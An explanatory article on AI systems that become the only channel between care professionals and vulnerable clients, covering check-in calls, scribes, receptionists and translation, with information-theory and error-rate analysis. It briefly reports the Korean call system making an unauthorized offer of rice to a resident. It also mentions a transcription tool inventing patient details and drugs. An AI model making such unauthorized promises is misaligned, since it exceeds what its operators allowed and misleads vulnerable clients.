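# When an AI system becomes the only channel between a professional and a vulnerable client

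## What it means for an AI to be the only channel

Professionals in health and social care often reach the people they look after through an interpreter, a relative, a telephone line or an alarm pendant. Software built on large language models (AI systems that take in and produce ordinary language) now does part of that work. It telephones older people who live alone, translates between patient and doctor, writes consultation notes and sorts incoming messages by urgency. Some products answer the phone in a relative's voice. These systems make mistakes, as interpreters and relatives do. When doctor and patient also meet face to face, one of them has a fair chance of noticing a mistake, but a client and a professional whose only contact is through the system don't have that safeguard.

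Chung Yun-hee, who is 77 and lives on the outskirts of Seoul, was vomiting in her bathroom in late 2024 when an AI system called her smartphone. South Korean cities and counties use the system to check on isolated older people. Chung managed a few strained words and hung up. The system alerted a social worker, and within hours she was in surgery for an acute hernia, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026). She rarely had a chance to talk with her family, according to ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026), so the automated call was probably one of her few regular contacts.

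A social worker in this arrangement relies on the records of the call. According to NAVER, the company behind the service, officials use an automated report after the call to follow up with people who need attention. When another client mentioned a fractured rib, the social worker's screen showed "pain around the chest" in red, and the social worker could check the transcript and the recording. The Star also reports that a loud television can disrupt the system. If the system had reported Chung's few words as small talk, the office might have seen a completed call and an unremarkable report, and had no reason to ring her.

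### Client, intermediary, only channel, second route

The client is the patient, care recipient or relative whom a professional or family member is trying to reach. A client is vulnerable when illness, age, disability, language, isolation or dependence on others makes it hard for them to notice, correct or get around a failure of communication. An intermediary is a person or system that carries messages between client and professional and can change them. This includes an interpreter but not a plain telephone line. The intermediary is the only channel when all contact passes through it in practice, even if another route exists on paper. A second route is a way for client and professional to reach each other that does not depend on the AI intermediary.

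That last condition is stricter than it looks, because even a direct call can depend on the system. Chung's social worker can ring her directly, but if a social worker rings only the people whom the system has flagged, everyone without a flag is out of reach. The Korean service goes further, since social workers monitor all the conversations, but they are still monitoring only what the call picked up. A useful test for any supposed second route is to ask when the office last learned something through it that the AI had no part in.

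An AI can become the only channel by rule, as when someone decides that discharge questions go only to the AI. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a case close to this in a composite story based on the experiences of real nurses. An older man in hospital faces an "AI nurse" on a wall screen. The system cannot make out his accented speech, he does not understand how to follow up with his specialists, and he wants to talk to a human. He throws a shoe at the screen. The AI is not his only channel, however, because a human nurse is on the ward.

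An AI system can also become the only channel without anyone deciding that it should. Visits become less frequent, the line that staff used to answer goes to voicemail, and only the automated call remains. Korean welfare officials were making check-in calls themselves before they asked for an AI version, and a Naver executive told The Star that there were "too many people and not enough hands". ICT&health calculates that a five-minute daily call to every resident over 65 in the Netherlands would occupy roughly 63,000 full-time workers, each talking for five hours a day. With staffing needs on that scale, a lapsed service is hard to restore. *AI가 24시간 어르신 돌본다…NHN, 'AI 스마트홈' 공개* (한, 2026) reports that NHN, a South Korean technology company, is building an AI "smart home" to watch over older people in the hours when no care worker is there. The plan doesn't remove any visits, but a manager short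 of money could see that those hours are now covered and let the next visit go.

Some clients had little human contact to lose. In *AI companion dolls offer comfort to South Korea's ageing population*, Devadasan (2026) cites the country's 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024 as a sign of growing isolation.

A lapse is harder to put right than a rule. After a lapse, the leaflet still lists the old phone number, and a client, a relative or a regulator has no written rule to contest.

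### The five functions of an intermediary

An intermediary can do five things with a message:

- collect it, by putting questions to the client and recording the answers;
- translate it into another language;
- summarise it, as an AI scribe does (software that records a conversation and writes the professional's notes from it);
- select, which means settling which messages or clients reach the professional, and how soon;
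- answer for someone, as a proxy. The app A.I.ways Call, the subject of Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*, mimics the voices of family members.

Zhou (2025), in *Beyond Chat*, instead sorts language-model systems by their role for the user, as companion, coach, mediator or curator. Translation falls under mediation and filtering under curation. That scheme suits a person alone with a chatbot, but when a system connects two people, it is more useful to ask what happens to the message on the way. One system may perform several of the functions in a single call, as NAVER's does when it collects and summarises, and selects through its alerts.

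In each function, the system can drop or add information. An omission is anything the client said or showed that does not reach the professional. A hallucination is content in the system's output that its input does not support. Hallucinations can reach the client as well as the professional. For example, the Korean system once generated an unauthorized offer to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of cash.

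Most deployed systems still have some human contact beside them. Busan Metropolitan City is running a scheme in which home sensors track sleep and daily activity around the clock and welfare professionals phone every week. The weekly call is a second channel as long as every household gets it, not just those with unusual sensor readings. ICT&health describes a Finnish calling service, Aapo, designed to supplement family and carers, and a Madrid pilot in which municipal staff review the cases that need attention. Documented cases in which an AI is strictly the only channel are rare, and most of the evidence comes from arrangements that come close to this.

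### The data processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, sets a limit on what any intermediary can pass on. Let X be the client's state, Y what the AI receives (the sound of a call, for instance) and Z what it passes to the professional. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain an observer is about X. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the observer learns Y. The difference between them is the mutual information, the amount that Y reveals about X:

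I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If the system makes Z out of Y, and out of nothing else that bears on the client, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The data processing inequality implies that a report made from a call cannot contain more information about the client than the call did, however good the software is.

The proof is short, and its last step identifies the loss exactly. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, splits the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways, according to which of them the observer learns first:

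I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The final term is zero, because someone who has the whole call learns nothing more about the client from a report made from it. So I(X;Y) exceeds I(X;Z) by I(X;Y|Z), which is never negative and measures what someone who has read the report would still learn about the client from the recording. This holds even if the system words its reports partly at random, as language models do, as long as the randomness has nothing to do with the client.

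Suppose a client is equally likely to be well, in pain, confused or frightened, and the call makes clear which. The call then carries two bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A report with only two possible entries, "no concern" for the client who is well and "follow up" for the rest, carries about 0.81 bits. To recover the other 1.19 bits, someone has to return to the recording or the client, because rereading the report or giving it to a more capable model can't restore them. If the client's distress never came through on the call, because the line broke up or she kept it to herself, the recording won't contain it either.

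*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to summaries that AI systems pass to each other, and gives an argument that doesn't use entropy. Someone with the full text could always write the summary herself and then decide as its reader would, so her best possible decision is at least as good as the reader's.

People with a morning's recordings to get through do not make the best possible use of them. Tran and Kiela grant that a machine that uses a long text badly may do better with a well-made set of intermediate messages. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information relative to the reader's computing power, so processing can "create usable information" for a limited reader, much as decrypting an intercepted message does. A social worker may well learn more from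 forty good summaries than from forty recordings she has no time to play, but a complaint that a summary leaves out is no more usable to her than before.

A professional who can question the AI also does better than one who gets a fixed report. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compared the two methods at equal length, using small language models to look up facts. When the sender did not know which fact the reader would need, question and reply found it in all 100 cases, while a fixed selection of facts included it in 74. When the sender did know, both methods scored 100. This is encouraging for systems that keep the full conversation and let staff query it, although the questions still reach only Y.

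The inequality holds, in Chodrow's words, "in the absence of additional information sources". An AI that also reads health records or home sensors has such sources. If W stands for them, the upper limit on the report's information about X rises from I(X;Y) to I(X;Y,W), and the professional may learn something the client never mentioned. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares what patients tell a coaching program with their medical records and flags conflicts, such as a patient who has stopped taking a drug that the record lists as current. The extra inputs make the intermediary better informed, but they don't provide a second route, because one fault in the system can cut off the conversation, the record and the sensor together.

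### A thousand clients

In an illustrative example, an agency looks after 1,000 clients, 20 of whom are in trouble in any given week. Its AI channel flags clients for attention. The channel's sensitivity is the share of clients in trouble whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of clients not in trouble whom it leaves unflagged. At a sensitivity of 90%, the channel flags 18 of the 20 on average and misses 2. If the misses are independent, about one week in eight will pass without a miss, which may reassure the staff more than it should.

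Suppose the agency now adds a second route, a volunteer who visits clients and finds half of those in trouble, whether or not the AI flagged them. On average, she finds one of the two clients the AI misses each week, which cuts the misses from about 104 a year to 52. This depends on her not tending to miss the same people as the AI. A volunteer who telephones may miss the same hard-of-hearing clients that the automated call missed. She might still find ten people in trouble, but if the AI had already flagged all ten, the weekly misses would stay at two.

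Suppose the agency pays a reviewer to read the AI's summary of every call. She can catch a warning sign that the summary includes but the system failed to flag, though she may miss it too. Such failures depend partly on where the agency sets its alert threshold. But if a client mentions falling and the summary leaves that out, reporting only that she is sleeping well and eating breakfast, the reviewer has no way to notice the warning sign from the summary.

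A sensitivity of 90% is also high for a channel with several steps. If speech recognition, summarising and selection each keep a given cue with probability 0.9, and they fail independently, the cue survives all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The channel would then lose the cues from five or six of the agency's 20 clients. If the failures are not independent, the survival rate could be as low as 70%, if each step loses a different tenth of the cues, or as high as 90%, if all three lose the same tenth.

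Pugh and colleagues measured such a drop in their system across 675 coaching sessions of 26 patients, which mixed real text messages with invented clinical scenarios. The component that compares statements with records caught 84.4% of the planted discrepancies when tested alone, but 70.8% when it had to work from what an earlier step had extracted from the conversation. The researchers traced the difference to clinical details lost during extraction. Testing only the comparison component would have overstated how well the full system detects discrepancies.

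Small losses early in the pipeline can also do disproportionate damage. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 recorded consultations with actors playing patients, and kept the rest of an AI scribe's pipeline fixed. Steady background noise raised the word error rate (the share of wrong words) by only 0.71 percentage points, but nearly doubled the share of unsafe outputs from 13.6%. A supervisor monitoring the word error rate would see almost no change. Another AI model graded the outputs against references that physicians had checked. In one of the published errors, a patient says she does not see a larger circular rash, but the transcript omits the "don't" and the note records a rash.

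### Why misses stay invisible

In the example, the agency sees 18 correct alerts a week. It would see the same 18 if 36 clients were in trouble and the channel caught half of them. The number of correct alerts depends on both how many clients are in trouble and what share of them the channel flags, and the agency can't work out either from the alerts alone. The volunteer's visits let it estimate the share flagged, which is the channel's sensitivity. If nine of the ten people she finds in trouble already have a flag, the sensitivity is about 90%; if only five do, it is closer to 50%. This works only if she also visits people without a flag, and if the cases she misses are independent of those the AI misses.

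An agency always learns about its system's false alarms, because each one takes up staff time, but it hears very little about the clients the system misses. A supervisor of the Korean service told The Star that an older person who says "I'm so weak I'm ready to die" is often using a figure of speech, and that staff who follow up often find the person cheerful. An agency that tunes its system on its own experience is therefore likely to drift towards fewer alerts. Accounts of the system's successes are also incomplete. The Star reports that the service has flagged hundreds of emergencies but gives no number for those it missed, and it is hard to see where such a number would come from.

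Some misses do surface later, through a hospital admission or a worried neighbour, but whoever then looks up the client may find a completed call with no concern noted. Software engineers have run into the same problem. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an AI agent that diagnoses computer faults, and found that the code around the model had cut short 3,827 of 11,189 results before the model received them. Within the truncated results, one list got through in 4.7% of calls and the list next to it in 99.3%, purely because of their order in the text. A run log records what a tool delivered, so it doesn't show what was lost before logging. Some of the agent's sub-processes passed on nothing at all, and the next stage treated this as if they had found nothing.

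In their controlled experiment, the agent still named the faulty process in all 15 runs with the cuts in place when that process was busy enough to show up elsewhere in the data, which gave the agent a second route to it. It needed a median of 68 tool calls, up from 53. Faults in software that was already running showed up mainly in the list that rarely arrived. In the earlier field data, the agent identified between 0 and 24 of 60 such faults, compared with 40 to 55 of 60 for the others. Sehgal and colleagues have not shown that the cuts alone explain this gap, and kernel traces are very different from social care. A similar pattern is still plausible for clients. Someone in loud, repeated distress would be noticed even through a poor channel, but someone who mentions a symptom once, in passing, would be missed if that remark were lost.

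Many services learn of their faults because people whose messages go astray usually complain. But a vulnerable client may not know what the professional received, and any complaint she made would have to go through the same system. The man in Wells and Park's story made himself understood with a shoe because a nurse was there to see it. On an automated call, the closest equivalent is hanging up. When Chung hung up, the system raised an alert. If it had only logged a short call, the social worker would have had nothing to ask about.

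## Getting the client's own words

An AI system can pass on a client's words only if the client answers, the system asks about the right thing, the client says it, and the software recognizes the words correctly. Staff can sometimes correct a recognition error by playing the recording, but they can't use it to recover anything the client didn't say.

Much of the evidence on these steps comes from CareCall, also called Talking Buddy, the NAVER service that rang Chung Yun-hee.

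### How CareCall works

The first version of NAVER's care call service, in March 2020, did little more than ask whether people had a fever. Phone calls suited older people, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*. In November 2021, NAVER rebuilt the service around its own large language model, HyperCLOVA, so that it could hold a conversation. By May 2022, 20 of South Korea's 226 municipalities were using it, and by March 2025 it had reached 140 institutions and about 30,000 clients.

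*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that phones clients once or twice a week to talk for two or three minutes about daily life. A member of staff first registers the client on a web platform. After each call, software rates what the client said on five topics (meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise) as positive, negative or unknown, and staff see the ratings on a dashboard. The "unknown" rating is sensible because it distinguishes a client who never mentioned sleep from one who slept well.

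Jo, Epstein and their co-authors did their research in the summer of 2022, when CareCall was new. They observed workshops with 14 clients and interviewed 20 other people: five clients, five of the workers who monitored the calls, and ten developers. The clients and workers came from a pilot in Seoul with 301 middle-aged people who lived alone, most of them on welfare benefits. The workers liked CareCall. One, who had 26 clients, doubted that she could have called them all twice a week herself, and another compared it to a patrol that goes ahead and reports back.

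However, the clients in the workshops had rarely missed a call, and most people in the pilot also received check-in calls from public officers, which the AI calls did not replace. The interviews therefore can't show what happens to a client who has only the AI calls. One worker's experience suggests that some people were close to that situation. She said a few clients cried when she rang and told her they would otherwise not have spoken a word that day.

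### Who picks up the phone

In Jeongeup, a rural area with few carers, 2,990 people agreed to receive calls from CareCall for three months. Their average age was almost 78, and 36% lived alone. *Who is left behind?* (Choi, Khor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.2% of the participants answered none of their 12 or 13 calls. This was more likely among people with lower incomes, people with more functional limitations (such as difficulty with everyday physical tasks), and people who lived with others, who may have had less use for the calls.

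Other results from Jeongeup are more favourable to the service. Older participants, those living alone and those with more depressive symptoms answered more of their calls. How often someone was in contact with family and friends made no clear difference. CareCall reached many of the people it is meant for, but missed some whose poverty or disability gives office staff just as much reason to worry about them.

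The office can at least see when a client doesn't answer, and in most municipalities officers contact anyone who has missed a certain number of calls in a row. But if the agency with 1,000 clients, 20 of them in trouble, had the same rate as Jeongeup, 112 clients would never pick up. If clients in trouble are no more likely than others to be silent, the calls never reach about two of the 20, and the system's sensitivity cannot exceed 89% unless the agency treats silence as a warning sign. If it does, staff must follow up with 112 people to find about two who are in trouble. More of the 112 would be in trouble if, as seems likely, functional limitations make both trouble and silence more common.

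Choi and colleagues could describe the 335 people who never answered the calls because everyone in the study had also completed a face-to-face survey. From the calls alone, the researchers would have known only that these people had not picked up.

A client who answers the phone may still not get the message. In late 2025, Silverchain, an Australian provider of home care for older people, tried using AI calls to confirm, move and cancel appointments. Kwasnicka, Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Acceptance of Conversational AI for Scheduling Outbound Calls*, report that the system delivered its message in 74.2% of the 915 calls in which a client engaged with it. It failed to verify the client's identity in 130 calls (14.2%), and clients abandoned another 39 partway through. Only 21 calls went on to the call centre.

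The pilot's organisers point to high acceptance, since 86.8% of eligible clients stayed in the pilot and fewer than 0.5% complained. The retention rate is good evidence that older people will tolerate such calls. The low complaint rate is weaker evidence, because a client who failed the identity check may not know what she missed. A missed message did little harm in this pilot, because a client who wasn't told about a changed appointment would find out when the care worker came at an unexpected time. If a welfare call fails in the same way, there is no scheduled visit to reveal it.

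### What the system asks

In 2022, local officials wanted CareCall to screen clients for dementia and ask whether they were taking their medicines. The developers could not do this, one engineer explained, because they could train the model to be more likely to ask a given question but could not guarantee that it would. Language models have since become much better at following instructions, and The Star reports that hospitals now use CareCall to remind older patients to take their medication.

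The lack of time has been a more lasting problem. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared the original CareCall with a version that stores facts from earlier calls and asks about them later. They analysed 1,252 calls to 147 people. The calls averaged about 75 seconds without memory and 88 seconds with it, and the system ended each conversation after at most 15 exchanges.

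Because the calls are so short, talking about one topic leaves less time for others. Clients gave details of a health problem in 59.4% of the calls with memory, against 26.9% of those without. But they mentioned sleep in only 33.3% of the calls with memory, against 50% without, and gave details of physical activity in 11.6%, against 22.3%. Part of the difference in sleep arises because the researchers counted insomnia as a health problem. They also point to the cap on exchanges and to NAVER's decision to prioritize health. A social worker who heard less about poor sleep after the system gained memory might think her clients were sleeping better.

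CareCall also ends a call early when the client does not answer its questions or gives several simple answers in a row. This is considerate towards people who want to get off the phone, but it also means that the clients who say the least are asked the fewest questions, including any who are slow to speak because they are ill, exhausted or hard of hearing.

A badly chosen question can make a client stop talking about a subject. The version without memory kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk. One woman, who could not walk, sighed and asked how she was supposed to exercise. Another told the system to stop playing a recording at her, then hung up without speaking on four weekly calls in a row, so the calls recorded nothing about her health for a month.

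### What the client says

Khor and Choi (2026), in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, sorted 2,727 clients in Jeongeup into six groups by 17 measures of their calls, such as the range of words they used and the share of silence. "Silent Users", who answered reliably but said very little, made up 24%. Another 12% spoke little and hesitantly, and 9% rarely responded at all.

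The two analyses from Jeongeup seem to disagree about smartphones. In the first, smartphone owners answered fewer calls, but in the second, they were more common among the engaged clients. The most likely explanation is that the first measured who answers, while the second mostly measured how people talk once they have answered. A client without a smartphone may welcome the call and still have little to say. An office that judged its service by the share of calls answered would miss this.

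Older people can be brief even when they have asked for help themselves. *Exploratory analysis of real personal emergency response call conversations* examined calls from personal alarms that older people wear or keep at home. From their first turn, older callers spoke more slowly and in shorter turns than care providers who called on someone's behalf, and gave more one-word replies. An older caller might say only "hello?" or "yes" and wait for the human call taker to ask what was wrong.

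*AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of a larger set of automated calls, using 2024 transcripts from two public check-in services in Seoul. One service used a language model to hold open-ended conversations, and the other followed a fixed script. The researchers divided clients into high-engagement and low-engagement groups by the length of their replies, measured in eojeol, the units that Korean writing separates with spaces, which correspond roughly to words. The high-engagement group averaged 1.36 eojeol per turn and the low-engagement group 0.50. If the average includes empty turns, at least half of the low-engagement group's turns contained no transcribed words.

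Words for pain, anxiety and resignation were 2.7 to 3.4 times as frequent in the high-engagement calls, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Without that adjustment, they would be roughly seven to nine times as frequent per turn. Polite thanks were about equally common in both groups (a ratio of 1.05). Clients in the high-engagement group often combined their thanks with accounts of severe loneliness or chronic pain, so a client who says "thank you" may still be in great distress.

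How much "I'm fine, thank you" should reassure a social worker depends on how often clients in trouble say it too. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the agency's clients who are well give this answer, and 60% of those in trouble do. The agency then hears it from 894 of its 1,000 clients, 12 of whom are in trouble. The answer lowers the chance that a given client is in trouble from 2% to about 1.3%, but an agency that closes cases because of it will miss 12 of its 20 clients in trouble, even if every call goes as planned.

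Yesil goes further and argues that rigid scripts suppress the signs of distress, which may well be true. Clients of the language-model service were more likely to be in the high-engagement group, as were women and older people. But the researchers worked from existing transcripts and did not randomly assign clients to a service. Districts in Seoul make their own arrangements. Asia Business Daily reports that Gangnam-gu has adopted CareCall, while most districts use a weekly service from SK Telecom. Clients of the two services can therefore differ in where they live, how they enrolled and how well they hear. The analysis accounted for gender, age, type of service and prior risk of a solitary death, but not for many other differences.

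Even a perfect comparison of scripts would not explain why a particular client gave a short reply. She may be well and on her way out, too low or too tired to talk, or unwilling to confide in a machine, or she may have given a full answer that the software missed. To tell these apart, researchers would have to randomly assign clients of the same office to a script or an open conversation, then visit them soon after the call to see how they were. A trial in the ISRCTN registry will instead randomise older Koreans to either AI calls twice a week on top of usual care or usual care alone. It should show whether the calls help people who still have human carers.

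Clients who want to explain themselves may still leave out what matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what to do. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and the rest used any source they liked. When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the other group. Participants often typed in only some of the scenario's details. Some of the gap also arose because they did not take up a model's correct suggestion.

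The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants also had the relevant symptoms written down for them, which few clients do. A woman with chest pain and a sore hip has to decide for herself which to mention.

Clients sometimes withhold information deliberately. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes a system that interviews patients about their history. Because they may not answer truthfully when it asks directly about suicide, its designers also want it to infer risk from what patients mention along the way, such as painful illness, poor sleep or past self-harm. This only works with patients who talk at some length.

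### People who tell a machine more

Some clients find a machine easier to talk to. In the interview study, one client felt sorry for the public health officer who had to ring at the weekend, but felt no such guilt about the AI. Another, who was depressed, disliked turning down friends who rang to suggest dinner. The memory study cites older experiments with similar findings, including one by Lucas and colleagues (2014) in which people talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it.

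This is a serious point in favour of the AI call for a client who would hide her troubles from a social worker. But the experiment depended on people believing that no human was involved, and CareCall exists so that a human can learn about the client's troubles. A client might speak less freely if she remembers that an official may play the recording, and if she forgets, she may tell the office things she would not have chosen to share. Some clients in the memory study worried about privacy when the system brought up sensitive health matters.

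The rise in health details in the same study is the best evidence that clients disclose more to a better system, but the true effect is probably smaller. The two versions ran in different municipalities, and Jo and colleagues did not assign clients at random. They also dropped 27 people from the memory group because the system never used its memory with them in ten weeks. Some of those 27 had presumably told it little worth remembering, while people who said equally little stayed in the comparison group.

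Within the memory group, each additional question that drew on an earlier call was associated with 7.7% more detail per call. This is encouraging, although the influence could run both ways, since a client who says more gives the system more to ask about. Details can also emerge slowly. In her first call, one woman said she had pain all over and it was hard to describe it all. By the third she was talking about 15 years of insomnia, and in the tenth she said she needed a joint replacement and could not afford one.

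A good district nurse might have learned about the joint in one visit, or the woman might never have told her. Neither the memory study nor the Seoul transcripts include human callers, so neither shows which outcome is more common.

### What the machine hears

All the disclosure figures in the memory study come from transcripts in which the researchers had corrected speech recognition errors by hand. During the calls, the model replied to the uncorrected text, so it did not receive everything that clients said. In more than a fifth of calls in both groups, clients ignored something the system had said, and the researchers suspect that client and software were often talking over each other. The Star also reports that CareCall occasionally cuts people off in mid-sentence.

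Background noise also makes it harder to capture the client's words. It hampered both CareCall and the AI scribe that Jiang and colleagues tested. People who live alone often keep the television on for company, so an office can't assume a client's home will be quiet.

Some general practices in South Yorkshire, England, use an AI receptionist named Emma. Healthwatch Rotherham, the local health and social care watchdog, found that the system could not always understand callers with broad Yorkshire accents. One patient told the watchdog that Emma never understood them and that they hung up without booking an appointment. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) relays the watchdog's findings from the BBC and *The Guardian*. The practices say Emma can take many calls at once, so nobody has to wait on hold.

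These complaints don't show how many callers Emma fails. But the practice would have had trouble learning about this patient from its own phone system, where a caller who gives up on the software looks much like one who has changed their mind. The complaint came to light because Healthwatch collects complaints separately. A patient with the same accent who also had dementia would be less likely to complain.

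Landymore also mentions a hospital transcription tool that made up details about patients and referred to nonexistent drugs. Such errors are harder to notice than a gap in the transcript because the sentence looks complete.

Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, could make several of these steps fail at once. People with aphasia may pause for a long time while searching for a word, say the wrong one or manage only fragments. Software that treats a pause as the end of a turn will interrupt them, and a rule that ends the call after silence or a few simple answers won't give them the time they need. One man in the Seoul interviews had been paralysed on his right side by a stroke the year before, and was afraid of having another while he was alone. If another stroke took away his speech, he might still be able to pick up the phone when CareCall rang, but the system would have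 to distinguish his silence from that of someone who didn't feel like talking.

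## Translating between client and professional

When a client and a professional don't share a language, an interpreter, a relative or an AI system has to translate between them, and errors can enter in both directions. Most research on these errors comes from consultations with doctor and patient in the same room, or from acted scripts. It gives a fair idea of how often translation goes wrong, but a much poorer one of what happens to a client the professional never meets.

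### What an interpreter does

Interpreters do more than convert words. Hudelson, Dominicé Dao and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreter-mediated diabetes consultations*, analysed eight recordings from a Basel clinic where the clinicians spoke German and the patients Turkish. In one, a doctor asked whether a man's pain had got worse. He told the interpreter that the pain had kept him awake, stopped at the swimming pool and started again at home. The interpreter repeated the question, then began her report to the doctor by explaining that he had not given a direct answer. With a literal translation, the doctor would have heard about the swimming pool sooner, but might not have realised that the man had not answered her question. In another consultation, the interpreter warned that the patient might not be following the explanation. An app that only translates each utterance as it arrives does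 not point out either problem.

Interpreters also filter what people say. The Basel patients asked eight questions of their own about their health, all with a professional interpreter present, and only four reached the clinician and got an answer. The interpreter ignored the others or answered them herself. The two professional interpreters in the study had little training, and the doctors made their job harder, with one speaking 25 sentences before pausing.

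Clients may speak differently through an interpreter, even an accurate one. *The Use of Automated Machine Translation to Translate Figurative Language* found that Spanish-speaking patients in psychiatric interviews spoke about half as many words per minute through a human interpreter as they did to an interviewer who spoke Spanish. The time the interpreter spent talking may account for some of that gap. The patients also used fewer figures of speech, and a psychiatrist might have wanted to hear more of them.

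Researchers usually sort interpreting errors by what happens to the message:

- an omission leaves out something the speaker said;
- an addition puts in something the speaker did not say;
- a substitution replaces one meaning with another, such as "burning" for "itching";
- false fluency is the use of a word that is wrong or does not exist in the language, by someone who knows the language less well than they think.

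Clinicians also make false-fluency errors when they try to speak Spanish themselves. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which the interpreter did not correct the clinician in 42% of such errors. In the rest, the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone.

### How often human interpreters make errors

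Kwan and colleagues' review includes a 2012 study in which Flores and colleagues analyzed 57 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters took part in 20 visits and ad hoc interpreters (untrained people, often relatives) in 27, while ten visits had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 a visit, and judged that 18% could have clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter.

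These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how many harmful errors a family faced. But they suggest that an ad hoc interpreter's mistakes were about as likely to matter as those doctors and families made without an interpreter.

Interpreters' training made a larger difference than whether they were classed as professionals. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, 2% of them potentially harmful. Those with less training made 33, of which 12% were potentially harmful. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially harmful error every four visits for the well-trained interpreters and four per visit for the others. A claim that an AI "matches human interpreters" therefore means little without knowing how much training those interpreters had.

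Most patients also don't get a well-trained interpreter. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found that these departments seldom use professional interpreters. In British general practice, relatives interpret when an interpreter cancels or doesn't arrive, according to *Delivery of interpreting services in UK primary care by population needs*.

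### Relatives who interpret

Relatives are convenient interpreters, and *Preferences and challenges regarding medical decision-making among patients with a migration background* reports that Belgian GPs often preferred them to translation apps. But a son or daughter who interprets has to speak for the patient while holding views of their own. In one of the Basel consultations, the doctor told a woman to stop taking one of her medicines and asked whether she had understood. Her son replied that she had, and the doctor moved on although the woman herself had said nothing.

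For *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* (2019), Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues recorded 20 Azeri-speaking patients in Tehran emergency departments, each with a relative interpreting. The relatives made 34 additions and 13 omissions when they translated the patient's words for the doctor, but only seven additions and one omission in the other direction. Reviewers judged ten of the 34 additions clinically significant. All 15 relatives who lived with the patient added something to the patient's answers, compared with one or two of the five who lived elsewhere. Labaf and colleagues suggest that relatives who lived with the patient knew more about the patient's condition and added what they knew.

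Some of those additions may have been true and useful. A daughter who says that her mother has stopped taking her tablets gives the doctor information that the mother's reply did not contain. But the doctor takes it for the mother's own answer and doesn't ask her why she stopped.

When relatives interpret, they or the patient may also withhold information. A professional interpreter in *What is needed in culturally competent healthcare systems?*, an Australian study, said that patients' children sometimes "interpret half the truth". According to *Impacts of language barriers on healthcare access and quality*, which covers patients in Addis Ababa, a relative may not pass on a diagnosis such as end-stage cancer, and a patient may conceal a sexually transmitted infection from the relative who is interpreting. An AI translator has an advantage here because the patient can describe the infection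 without a relative in the room.

An AI system may still answer instead of translating, because language models can also hold conversations. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT transcripts of real consultations and told it to return only the translation, without replies or recommendations. A model also lacks the daughter's knowledge of the patient, so if it fills a gap in the patient's answer, it can only supply something that patients commonly say.

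Professionals can often tell when a relative who is interpreting leaves things out. In *General practitioners’ experiences in consultations with foreign language patients*, Danish GPs described long exchanges between patient and relative that were translated as a word or two. One GP would interrupt and ask what they were talking about. An AI system can drop half an answer and still return a complete, well-formed sentence, and if all contact passes through the system, the professional doesn't hear the long exchange either. Briva-Iglesias (2026) warns in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* that fluency is an unreliable guide to safety because a readable text can contain the wrong dose.

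### AI against trained interpreters

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) is the comparison least favourable to AI, and it tested an app that many clinics already use because it is free. The researchers took 14 segments of physicians' speech from recorded consultations, leaving in the "ah"s and "um"s. An investigator read each segment aloud to Google Translate's voice mode, once for each of six languages, while interpreters translated the same segments from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician judged whether the errors mattered without knowing which version was which.

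The app made clinically significant errors in 28 of 84 translations (33.3%) and the interpreters in four (4.8%). The gap varied widely by language:

| Language | App: clinically significant errors (of 14) | Interpreter: clinically significant errors (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

In one case, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who follows the second version may skip a medicine the doctor wanted her to take daily.

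The interpreters who outperformed the app had fairly modest qualifications. They had completed a four-week course, and none held national board certification. But the segments averaged 78.5 words, and a doctor using an app can speak one sentence at a time, which might reduce the errors. The same 14 segments were also used in every language, so the 84 results are weaker evidence than 84 independent results would be.

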